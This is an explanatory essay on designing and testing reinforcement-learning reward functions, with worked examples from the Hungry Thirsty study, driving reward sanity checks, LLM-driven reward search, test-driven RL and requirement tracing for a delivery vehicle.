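The participants talked aloud as they worked, and 83 percent of them explained their rewards by comparing how good it is to be in each state. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and should get 1, being both is worst and should get −1, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This participant therefore gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. Each number is defensible on its own, but the agent maximises the sum of the rewards it receives, so each number counts every time the agent is in that state.

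A simplified version of the game shows what goes wrong. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, as in the hardest layout of the smaller grid, and thirst returns exactly ten steps after the agent leaves the water. The agent can spend 20 steps drinking once, walking to the food, eating once and walking back thirsty, or it can spend all 20 steps drinking.

| State | Reward | Steps on the round trip | Steps if it stays at the water |
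|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 9 | 0 |
| **Total reward** | | **3 + 1 − 9 = −5** | **6** |

The agent earns more by never eating, and Booth and colleagues found that the best policy for this reward function is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely. As with the crashed drive and the parked car, adding up a few rewards would have exposed the fault.

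Some participants saw the danger. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet this participant's own function gave 0.5 for that state, along with 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −0.05 for being both. In the simplified game, the function works when the food is three steps away. The round trip then takes 14 steps, seven of them spent eating, and earns 4 × 0.5 + 7 × 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 8.85, compared with 7 for staying at the water for the same time. When the food is nine steps away, the round trip earns 5.55, compared with 10 for staying at the water.

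The published results show the same pattern. Of the 30 submitted functions, 25 were valid in the layouts with food and water closest together, but only 14 were valid in the layouts with food and water furthest apart. The game placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent. A participant who happened to get easy layouts would have seen the agent eat and had no reason to doubt the reward function.

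Trial and error guarantees good behaviour only in the training environment, as Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) note in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind, and having the agent act cautiously in new ones. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the robot look for new environments where the current reward might fail and show them to the designer. The designer still has to recognise the failure, but finding test cases no longer depends on chance.

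### Language models take over the loop

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and asked for 16 reward functions at a time. It trained an agent on each, kept the reward whose agent scored best on the task, and told the model how each term had changed during training. The model then wrote 16 new versions, and the process ran for five rounds in total. The resulting rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks. Eureka automates the search for a reward that trains well, but someone must first define how to measure success.

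*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* divides such systems into five stages. A language model generates candidate rewards. The system then screens them, trains agents on those that pass, evaluates the agents, and selects which rewards to revise in the next round. Screening is the only stage that can reject a reward before training, and some methods use it just to catch coding errors.

The study compared six published methods on 21 tasks, giving all but one of them the same budget of 40 trained agents per search. A method called REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates instead of refining a single winner, did best on three of the four benchmarks. No other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off across nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

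- evaluating the version of the agent that earned the most from its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback to the language model
- scoring candidates by task success
- letting the model see the last four turns of its work

Advice on reward engineering in the prompt was among the 26 that showed no clear benefit.

More rounds generally did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmarks' hand-written ones. The researchers measured this distance for four methods on the ten Meta-World tasks. From the first round to the last, it fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in 10. A search can therefore produce better-performing agents without converging on the reward its designers had in mind, much as Booth's experts could pick rewards that trained well with one algorithm. This doesn't prove that the new rewards are misaligned, because the hand-written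 ones have faults of their own.

### Screening candidates before training

The routine checks in this comparison verify only that the code parses, runs for one step and returns finite numbers. They don't test what behavior the reward encourages. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, all eight candidate reward functions passed these checks, but the agents trained on them had success rates ranging from 0 to 89 percent.

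*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a method that stores trajectories from earlier training and checks whether a new reward scores the successful ones above the failures. If too few do, the language model must revise the reward before any further training. The first reward has to go into training unchecked because there are no trajectories yet.

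CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the sum, because successful episodes often end early and a long failure could otherwise collect more. But the agent will maximise the sum, so averaging can hide a reward function that gives failure a higher total. Suppose a success takes 50 steps at an average of 0.8, for a total of 40, while an arm that hovers near its target for 200 steps averages 0.5, for a total of 100. This reward function would pass CARD's check because the success has the higher average, but, ignoring discounting, the agent would learn to hover, much like the arm that held its brick and never stacked it.

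For Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues screened candidate reward functions with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which scores from −1 to 1 how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories matches a set of preferences, in this case from a model that can interpret video. In their tests, TAC needed around 100 preferences to predict comfortably better than chance which agents the model would prefer after training. Their searches had collected at most 40, so they concluded that the screening had probably contributed little.

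*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tried a screen that doesn't need earlier training. The screen checked whether each reward function scored a scripted expert higher than an agent acting at random. It rejected none of roughly 600 candidates, and the researchers dropped it. A reward function has to be very wrong to fail such a test, so the result reflects the choice of trajectories more than the value of screening in general. A useful test would compare the expert with behaviour that a faulty reward function might plausibly favour, such as an arm that hovers.

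*EvoNav* (2026), a method for robot navigation, ranks candidate reward functions with quick formulas and small, briefly trained agents before full training. This works only if rewards that look good in the quick tests remain good in full training. Booth's near-zero correlations are a reason to check that assumption for each new task.

### What designers learn by watching

Trial and error can also be defended on the grounds that people often don't know exactly what they want until they see an agent do something else. Ma and colleagues argue that a written goal is often imperfect because language is vague, and that users refine their expectations by observing agents. They wanted agents to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. They had planned to measure this by time spent in contact with other cars, as earlier work had done, but some agents gained an advantage by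 taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers also measured time spent off the course.

Some qualities are also much easier to recognise than to write down. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that should trot but might earn a high reward for pulling itself along by its front legs. In the paper's system, a model describes what is wrong with each trained agent's movement from videos, and the system uses this description to design the next reward. In pairwise comparisons, human evaluators preferred its results to those of earlier methods between 51 and 63 percent of the time, which at the lower end is practically a tie.

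Human feedback made a larger difference in Gran Turismo. When one of the researchers commented after each round, all ten searches ended with an agent that stayed within the limits on collisions and time off course, compared with only three when a language model gave the comments. This supports keeping a person involved, although it doesn't show how much that person's idea of good racing changed.

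Knox and colleagues accept part of this defence. They think designers may change the reward after observing a trained agent if the observations have changed their understanding of which outcomes are good, and if the change only expresses that new understanding. Adding time off the course to the measure of good racing would qualify. Designers may also tune shaping rewards by trial and error if they define them separately, because shaping is part of the learning method, not the problem statement. Knox and colleagues object to changing the problem statement so that a particular algorithm does better on it. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn.

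Designers rarely separate the reward for outcomes from shaping, the extra reward meant to help the agent learn. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, eight used shaping, and none of the eight explicitly separated it from the reward for outcomes. In Booth's survey, 13 of the 24 practitioners had changed a reward because the agent had stopped improving, and 7 because it had found a loophole. Doubling a collision penalty is legitimate if the designer has realised that collisions are worse than the old penalty implied, but not if the only reason is that the agent learned faster with the new one. A later reviewer can tell why the penalty was changed only if the designer wrote down the reason.

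## Can a reward function be given acceptance tests?

Scoring example trajectories, which few of the practitioners in Booth's survey had done, is easy to turn into an acceptance test. Stakeholders compare two trajectories, A and B, and agree that A is worse. The reward function passes if A has the lower return. Knox and colleagues write the rule as

A ≺ B if and only if G(A) < G(B),

where ≺ means "is less preferred than" and G is the return. People find it hard to give drives consistent scores, but they can often tell which of two drives is better, and the test asks for nothing more.

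A reward function that fails on even one pair of trajectories is wrong, at least for those stakeholders. The failure doesn't show how wrong it is, although a failure on a pair that people feel strongly about is likely to be serious. A pass shows much less, because a test set contains only a few of the possible pairs that the reward function ranks.

### Eight sanity checks

This comparison is one of eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues devised for finding common errors in reward functions:

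1. Unsafe shaping: the reward encourages a way of behaving, and nothing guarantees that this is harmless.
2. Wrong preference order: people agree that one trajectory is better, and the reward function ranks it lower.
3. Wrong risk tolerance: the reward function favours a gamble that people would refuse, or the reverse.
4. Learnable loopholes: the reward encourages an undesirable pattern of behaviour.
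5. Missing attributes: the reward leaves out an outcome that matters.
6. Redundant attributes: two terms measure the same outcome.
7. Trial-and-error design: the designer tuned the reward to make an agent perform better.
8. Incomplete description: the reward function, discount factor, time step or ending conditions are not on record.

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward function has a problem, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Checks 2, 3 and 4 can serve as acceptance tests because they compare the returns of trajectories.

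### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return of three trajectories: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a drive that arrives safely (a collision appears to be impossible in the tenth task). They presumed that any reasonable group of stakeholders would rather leave the car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

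| Task | Penalty for the collision itself | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, reward for distance | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town, reward for speed | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town, following a set path | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Town, with a motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
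| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded street | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.42 |

Only the last two rows pass. (For the crash on the crowded street, the paper prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Its later calculations match −2,342.)

In the roundabout function, the crash penalty of 10 looks large but is small compared with the reward for driving. The car earns about 5 every tenth of a second, so the penalty cancels only a fifth of a second of driving. It would have to exceed 661 to rank the crash below the parked car. The function for the car with a motion planner instead penalises parking too heavily. It penalises the gap between the car's actual and desired speed throughout the episode, and that gap is largest when the car is parked.

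These returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but in the seven failing cases the return for crashing is at least 500 points higher, so modest changes to the assumptions would not reverse the order. The racing game is a special case because, as Knox and colleagues point out, real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

An agent trained on one of the other six functions would not try to crash, since arriving safely earns at least about twice as much. The fault matters when safe arrival is unlikely, for example in thick fog. A sensible driver might then stay at home, but these functions give a higher reward for setting off, even if a crash halfway is certain.

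### How many crashes a reward function allows

The intersection and crowded-street functions put the three trajectories in the right order, but the order doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. For this, Knox and colleagues use an indifference point, a concept from utility theory. They look for the probability of success, p, at which gambling on the drive is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

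G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

In the earlier example, arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. The equation becomes 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p is 5/6, or five arrivals for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 5 × 10 + 5 = 55 km per crash. The reward function therefore ranks any car that crashes less than once per 55 km above a parked one.

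The same calculation gives one crash per 0.11 km for the intersection function and one per 1.02 km for the crowded-street function. The crowded-street penalty rises with the square of the car's speed, which Knox and colleagues took to be 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. At 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, the result would be one crash per about 45 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far people drive per police-reported crash. They found that a car that crashes once per 1.02 km crashes about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, which implies roughly 2,000 km per crash for the drunk driver. They estimated the risk to be 37 times lower for a sober driver of the same age, which implies about 75,000 km per crash. None of the nine reward functions required driving as safe as the drunk teenager's.

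A well-trained agent may crash far less often than the rate at its reward function's indifference point, because every crash still lowers its return. But the same reward values also determine whether saving a minute justifies a slightly higher risk of collision, and a function that penalizes collisions so lightly will often get that tradeoff wrong too.

Stakeholders can also work backwards from a safety target to the penalty it requires. Let R be the reward for arriving, C the crash penalty and L the length of a trip, with 0 for staying parked. At the indifference point the car completes C/R trips per crash, plus half a trip before the crash itself, so the distance per crash is D = L × (C/R + ½). Solving for the penalty gives

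C = R × (D/L − ½).

With 10 for arriving and trips of 10 km, the targets above require these penalties:

| Distance per crash | Safe arrivals per crash | Crash penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 55 km | 5 | 50 |
| 2,000 km (drunk teenager) | 199.5 | 1,995 |
| 75,000 km (sober teenager) | 7,499.5 | 74,995 |

A penalty of 50 is thus about 1,500 times too small for the stricter target. The stakeholders still have to choose the target. Knox and colleagues treat the two kinds of driver as very rough bounds on what American society accepts, since it forbids drunk driving but lets 16-year-olds drive.

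The formula also shows how easily a penalty can stop matching what people agreed to. If the car makes 1 km trips instead, still earning 10 for each arrival, the penalty of 74,995 allows a crash every 7,500 km, ten times as often. The time limit also matters when the reward function penalizes waiting. The intersection task had a limit of 20 seconds in its simpler scenarios and 60 seconds where obstacles blocked the view. With the longer limit, the return for staying parked falls from −1 to −3, and the allowed distance per crash drops from about 110 metres to 47, if nothing else changes.

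Designers still choose such penalties by hand, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also describes a proposal to raise the penalty with the speed of impact. A recent example is the reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025). It gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. If only these final rewards count and staying parked earns 0, a car that hits another vehicle on every trip it fails to complete still ranks above a parked car, provided it arrives on more than two trips in seven. Hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as driving off the road. The function also has terms for speed and progress, and methods of this type often limit risk outside the reward, so these figures don't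 predict how the car would drive, but they give stakeholders specific rankings to accept or reject.

Another way to set the penalty is to express every outcome in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, using what people are willing to pay. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. If a completed trip is worth $10 more than staying at home, driving breaks even with staying at home at one death per 1.16 million trips.

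### The agent that learns not to move

Suppose an agent that is still learning to drive crashes on half its trips. With a crash penalty of 74,995, its average return from driving is about −37,500, compared with 0 for staying parked. The agent will correctly learn that it isn't good enough to drive, so it will stay parked and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues raise this objection to their own test, and it helps explain why designers choose small penalties.

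They reply that a small penalty solves the problem only for an agent at one level of skill. Driving scores higher than parking for the beginner only if the penalty is below 10, while for an agent that crashes once in 100 trips the limit is 990. The penalty would have to keep rising as the agent improves, even though the stakeholders' view of crashes hasn't changed.

One solution is to start training with a policy that already drives reasonably well. The other is to keep the true penalty at 74,995 and define a separate, temporary shaping reward. At first, this could add 74,990 after each crash, so that the agent loses only 5. The designer then reduces the added amount to zero as the agent improves, after which the agent learns from the true reward alone. Stakeholders would apply their acceptance tests to the true reward, not to its temporary combination with the shaping reward. Knox and colleagues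 did not try this and list a demonstration as future work.

There is some evidence that penalties need not make an agent passive. In *RLVP* (2026), a penalty cut an agent's destructive actions to a sixth of their number under outcome reward alone, over five training runs, and the agent issued more productive commands than before. The paper sets four conditions for such a penalty:

- It applies to a definite action that a program can verify, not to a lack of progress.
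- The reward for the outcome remains the main reason to complete the task.
- The agent earns a matching credit for the compliant action.
- The agent can find the compliant action early in training and can't easily game it.

A crash penalty thousands of times larger than the reward for arriving would probably violate the second condition, at least early in training, which is another reason to phase the penalty in. The credit in the third condition is a bonus, so it needs to be tested for loopholes.

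### Choosing trajectories that expose loopholes

The loophole check in Knox's list starts with an agent that has already learned something undesirable. The designer takes a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour, changes as little as possible to remove it, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably has a loophole. In one of the reviewed papers, a racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track, even where another line would have been better, because it was rewarded for staying there.

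The comparison works just as well if the first trajectory comes from the designer's imagination. A starting set for most tasks could include:

- an idle trajectory, in which the agent does nothing until time runs out
- a quick ending, in which it crashes or falls over as soon as it can
- a loop, in which it keeps returning to the same state
- a minimum-effort trajectory, which satisfies the easiest terms and goes no further
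- a wrong-direction trajectory, which is a good one reversed or mirrored
- a slow success, which does everything right at half the speed

To check whether the reward function favors ending an episode early, the designer compares the penalty for failure with the total penalty for continuing. On the crowded street, a car that stays parked for the full two minutes loses 120. If the collision penalty had been only 100, crashing immediately would have earned a higher reward than waiting.

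Testing the loop requires scoring only one lap. If a lap takes 20 steps and earns a reward of 1, an agent can complete 50 laps in a 1,000-step episode, so the reward for success must be more than 50. If the episode has no time limit and rewards aren't discounted, no finite reward for success is large enough.

Minimum-effort tests sometimes have to compare policies instead of single trajectories. Knox and colleagues consider a reward equal to the proportion of the route that a car completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway. Another takes them to their destination on half of all trips and cancels the rest. Both have an expected return of 0.5, but they would much rather use the service that cancels. The reward function therefore fails the test, even though progress towards the destination seems an obvious measure.

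The slow success exposes a fault in the simplest version of the racing-game reward, which pays the car's speed at every step. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so a completed lap earns the same return at any speed unless rewards are discounted. Discounting makes a faster lap score higher. The designer should run each test both without discounting and with the discount factor the agent will use. In the town task that rewards speed, the discount factor was 0.9 and each step lasted a tenth of a second. A collision five seconds away then counts for about 0.5% of its nominal penalty, so the agent may have little incentive to avoid it until it is too late to brake.

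After testing the obvious pairs, the designer can look for pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues choose imagined trajectories to compare this way. If one reasonable set of weights favours A and another favours B, the stakeholders' answer rules one of them out. A pair on which every set of weights agrees can still reveal an error they all share, but it doesn't help to choose between them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also let at most two features differ in each pair, because they expect this to make the comparison easier. With many answers, a designer can calculate an overall score like TAC instead of treating each pair as a separate test.

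### Searching for edge cases

Hand-written trajectories cover only the situations somebody thought of. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, a program searches for others. The designer first chooses weights that make a car behave well in a few environments. The program treats this choice as evidence about the true weights and keeps 500 alternative sets of weights that fit it to varying degrees. It then examines 64 candidate environments and picks the one where the designer's next choice of weights should narrow down the alternatives most. The designer sees how the car behaves there and revises the weights.

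In the experiments, a car had to merge into the left lane of a simplified three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward combined six features. With simulated designers, the method improved the weights faster than showing the designers random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road.

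Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' university then designed rewards for the same task. The researchers wrote seven pass-fail tests to check for these faults: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable control, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. The method's rewards led to the fewest violations on average. However, the experts also rated some environments highly as edge cases even though the car broke none of the seven rules in them. In several of these, it narrowly missed another vehicle. Tailgating would also have passed all seven tests. A fixed list of forbidden events is therefore useful, but it can't replace people looking at what the car does.

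The method requires predicting how the car will behave under each set of weights. Here a planner could calculate this directly, so each proposal took about four minutes despite involving 32,000 planning problems. If each problem required reinforcement learning, the search would be impractical, but the designer could still collect test trajectories from an untrained or partly trained agent.

*CriticHack* (2026) shows that such trajectories can be informative. The researchers ran the initial policy once, scored every attempt with the candidate reward, and compared the average score for attempts that ended with the wrong object with the averages for successes and for all attempts. They tested reward models that learned to score robots from images, but the same check would work for hand-written functions. It took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. In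 nine studies, training with the rewards that the check flagged led to more wrong-object attempts than training with the correct reward, and training with the unflagged rewards did not. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The check can find only faults that the initial policy already displays, so it complements trajectories that the designer imagines.

### Testing the reward code in every state

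Programmers also use property-based tests, which check a general rule on many automatically generated inputs. For a driving reward, one rule might be that more damage never raises the reward if everything else stays the same. Another might be that mirror-image situations receive the same reward.

Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, wrote tests of this kind for reinforcement learning problems and algorithms. They planted small errors in the code of several agents to see whether the tests would find them. For three quarters of the agents, the tests caught 90 percent of the errors. Generic tests that work for any problem in the researchers' library caught almost half of all the errors. These tests verify that code matches its specification, so they would pass a crash penalty that is correctly programmed but far too small.

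A model checker goes further than random sampling by examining every state of a simplified model. *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues) applies this to a simulated racing car. The designer describes each goal, such as keeping to the middle of the road, as a small state machine whose states each give a reward. Other state machines generate the possible readings for position, speed and damage in discrete steps. The designer writes the requirements as logical formulas, and the model checker UPPAAL tests them against every combination of readings. If a formula fails, UPPAAL produces a counterexample. Once all the formulas hold, a program translates the model into the code that supplies the agent's rewards, which rules out errors from recoding it by hand.

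The reward model for the car had 21 states in six state machines. Mallozzi and colleagues report that the checks helped them fix mistakes before training, but not how many. They print two of the requirements as examples, and both show how hard it is to write such formulas. The first is meant to require a negative speed reward whenever the car is more than 10 km/h from its target speed on a straight road. The formula covers only a car that is too slow, so a reward for driving at 150 km/h would pass. The second is meant to require a positive total reward if the car is undamaged, in the middle of the road and close to its target speed. As printed, it applies only when the speed is both less than 10 km/h from the target and more than 10 km/h below it, which is impossible, so every reward function would pass. This may be a misprint, but tests that can't fail are a known risk in software, and the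 usual protection is to try each test on a function that is deliberately wrong.

Mallozzi and colleagues also trained agents to compare their reward with an existing formula. With their reward and no opponents, the car learned to complete 20 laps in 2.1 hours instead of 3.4, and it spent 84 percent of its time in the middle of the road instead of 61 percent. With opponents, it learned slightly faster but was stuck 37 percent of the time instead of 30. The new reward contained much more guidance than the old one, so these results don't show what the checking contributed.

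Both printed requirements concern the reward in a single state. As in Hungry Thirsty, the reward in every state can be defensible while the total reward favours the wrong trajectory. Checks on states can therefore supplement tests on whole trajectories but not replace them.

### Training an agent on the tests themselves

If stakeholders can write good tests for trajectories, they may not need a hand-written reward function. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces it with two kinds of test. A pass-fail test decides whether a trajectory meets a requirement, such as an average speed of at least 8. An indicative test measures how well the trajectory did, for example by reporting the speed. The aim is a policy whose trajectories pass all the pass-fail tests.

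The agent still needs a reward to learn from, so the program creates one by comparing pairs of trajectories from training. If both pass every test, they tie. Otherwise the one that passes more tests wins. If they pass the same number, the program compares them on individual tests, starting with the one that trajectories have passed least often. If that doesn't separate them, it compares the indicative measurements. A neural network learns a return that fits these comparisons, and a second one divides this return into rewards for single steps.

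Yu and colleagues prove that if the return never ranks a trajectory above one that is closer to passing every test, a certain type of training moves the policy towards the goal, or at least not away from it. They do not prove that their comparison rule produces such a return, and they call the rule a heuristic.

The experiments compared the method with the benchmark's hand-written rewards on simulated walking and running bodies. The table gives averages over ten trials of the best policy from each method. The two test-driven versions differ only in a technical detail of how the network learns.

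| Task | Measure | Required | Hand-written reward | Test-driven, version 1 | Test-driven, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, standing | Uprightness | 0.9 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | Height | at least 1.2 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
| Walker, running | Uprightness | 0.9 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| | Height | at least 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| | Speed | at least 8 | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |
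| Cheetah, running | Speed | at least 10 | 9.44 | 9.56 | 9.88 |
| Quadruped, running | Uprightness | 0.9 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| | Speed | at least 5 | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.56 |

The running walker is the best evidence for the method. The hand-written reward gave height three times the weight of uprightness, yet the agent trained on it ran too low. The test-driven agents stayed tall enough, and one was almost as fast. When Yu and colleagues added a test that required the body to reach a height of 1.5 at some point, the walker learned to jump as it ran, without anyone adjusting weights.

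No method reached the required speed in any of the three running tasks. The averages also hide some failures. The uprightness tests require at least 0.9 at every step, but the second version's quadruped averaged 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so it must sometimes have fallen below 0.9.

An agent that can't pass every test still needs a way to prioritize the requirements. With a required speed of 8, tightening the walker's uprightness threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 reduced its speed from 7.34 to 5.55. Yu and colleagues observe that the method tends to satisfy the easier requirements first and then meet the rest as far as it can, but stakeholders might want the harder ones to come first.

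The comparison rule can also produce an order that few people would accept. Suppose a car has three tests: it must hit nobody, arrive on time and avoid hard braking. In one drive, the car brakes gently and arrives on time but hits a cyclist. In another, it brakes hard to avoid the cyclist and arrives a minute late. The first drive passes two tests and the second only one, so the rule ranks the collision higher. Yu and colleagues note that designers can change the priorities to suit the task, and putting the collision test first would fix this example. But designers would then have to check the order of the tests against stakeholders' preferences, just as they would check the weights in a reward function. And because each test applies to a single trajectory, stakeholders still could not specify how many crashes per million kilometres they would accept.

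## Can every reward term be traced to a requirement?

Acceptance tests compare trajectories, so they reveal a missing outcome only if someone writes a pair that differs in it. Tracing instead means going through the stakeholders' needs and the reward terms one by one and recording which term serves which need. According to *TraceLLM* (2026), such links in ordinary software help teams to work out what a change will affect and to check compliance, but recording them is laborious and error-prone in large projects. The reward functions discussed so far have only a handful of terms, so a one-page table is enough.

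### Reading the links in both directions

A designer who starts from the needs looks for a reward term that serves each one, and any need without a term is a missing attribute. For driving, Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience, and effects on the world outside the car. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how many miles they drive per disengagement, which is when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. That measure covers only distance and a count of unwanted events, so using it as a reward function would leave most of the list without a term.

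For each term, the designer asks which need it serves. A term that serves none is either shaping or a mistake. Two terms that serve the same need may count it twice, as the penalties for collisions and repair costs did. Deleting the collision penalty would leave injuries unpenalized, and deleting the repair costs would do the same for wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to other objects, and damage to the car. The designer can then drop the last part, which the repair costs already include.

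Of the 19 driving papers reviewed, 13 used reward shaping, and another two arguably did. The rewarded behaviours included staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles, and steering straight at all times, which no passenger needs. The 13 include eight closely studied papers that did not separate shaping from the true reward, and only two of those eight acknowledged using it.

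This makes the results of such papers hard to interpret. If a trained car crashes often, either the algorithm learned badly or the reward function favoured the crashes. Readers need to know the car's return to tell which, and only three of the eight papers reported it. Readers could also tell which terms are shaping if each term had a recorded link to a need.

### From objectives to reward terms

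Shi and Knox propose a procedure for linking reward terms to requirements while the designer is still writing the reward function. It starts with a list of everything people want from the task. For each item, the designer asks why it matters, then asks the same about the answer, until only fundamental objectives remain. For example, people who want to avoid tolls usually want to save money. A penalty for tolls would discourage the car from taking a toll road even when the fuel savings exceeded the toll.

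The designer then finds something measurable for each fundamental objective. Shi and Knox give these examples:

| What people ask for | Fundamental objective | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Lower cost | Trip cost |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) |
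| Drive smoothly | Less passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction |

Peak acceleration is a poor measure of collisions. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 5 metres per second, the car slows by only about 0.24 metres per second. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the car's average deceleration is about 2.4 metres per second squared, whereas an emergency stop on a dry road can reach 8. A reward function that penalised peak acceleration would therefore rank hitting the pedestrian above braking hard to avoid them. Shi and Knox recommend using several different measures where an agent could game one of them, and a direct record of contact would be an obvious addition here.

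This procedure usually produces more measures than the reward function needs, so the designer next selects among them. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and assigns each variable a cost, such as the expense of measuring it. A variable is covered if it is in the reward function or if every variable with an arrow into it is covered. Shi and Knox prove that finding the selection with the lowest total cost that covers all the important outcomes is equivalent to a standard network problem, which computers can solve quickly.

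However, this step can replace an outcome with its causes. Suppose that collisions have a measurement cost of 10 and, according to the graph, depend only on the car's speed, which has a cost of 1, and its distance from the vehicle ahead, which has a cost of 2. The lowest-cost selection is speed and distance, for a total of 3, so the reward function omits collisions. It is left with rules about how to drive, including one that Knox and colleagues classified as shaping. A weighted sum of speed and distance can't stand in for collisions either, because a gap of two metres is dangerous at 100 km/h but harmless in a stationary queue. A designer can prevent this replacement by setting the cost of important outcomes to zero.

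The last step sets the weights by asking people to choose between imagined trips. Suppose the only terms left are time and cost, and a minute is worth between $0 and $1.60 to the person answering. The first question compares a 30-minute trip for $12 with a 40-minute trip for $4. Someone who prefers the cheaper trip values ten minutes at less than $8, or less than 80 cents a minute. For that person, the next question prices ten minutes at $4. Each answer halves the range, and ten answers narrow it to less than a fifth of a cent. With more terms, the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

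Each question divides the range that earlier answers left open, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. If someone who values a minute at $1 accidentally picks the cheaper trip when the faster one costs 80 cents more per minute saved, all their later answers will favour the faster trip, and the method will settle just below 80 cents. Repeating a few questions would expose the error.

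Shi and Knox offer proofs and take their bounds on the number of questions from earlier work on optimisation. They report no experiment, user study or trained agent. They designed the procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet shown that such people can carry it out.

### A trace table for a delivery vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) provides an example with numbers to trace. The paper presents AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS (a method for building safety arguments about machine learning) adapted to reinforcement learning. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. It should also avoid eight unsafe zones, where hazards such as radiation could damage the goods. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one every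 timestep, whatever it does.

In each step, the vehicle earns β times the distance by which it has come closer to the goal, where β is a constant. It loses 0.1 if it is in an unsafe zone and 10 if it hits the obstacle. The three safety requirements trace to these terms as follows:

| Requirement | Need behind it | Reward term | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR1: reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | Delivering the goods | β × distance gained | Energy, time and the 60% |
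| SR2: spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones | Keeping the goods intact | −0.1 per timestep in a zone | The limit of 20 |
| SR3: hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions | Protecting the staff who recover damaged vehicles | −10 per collision | The limit of 10% |

This trace leaves no requirement or reward term unmatched, so someone checking only for matches would call it complete. The last column shows why the table should also record the numbers.

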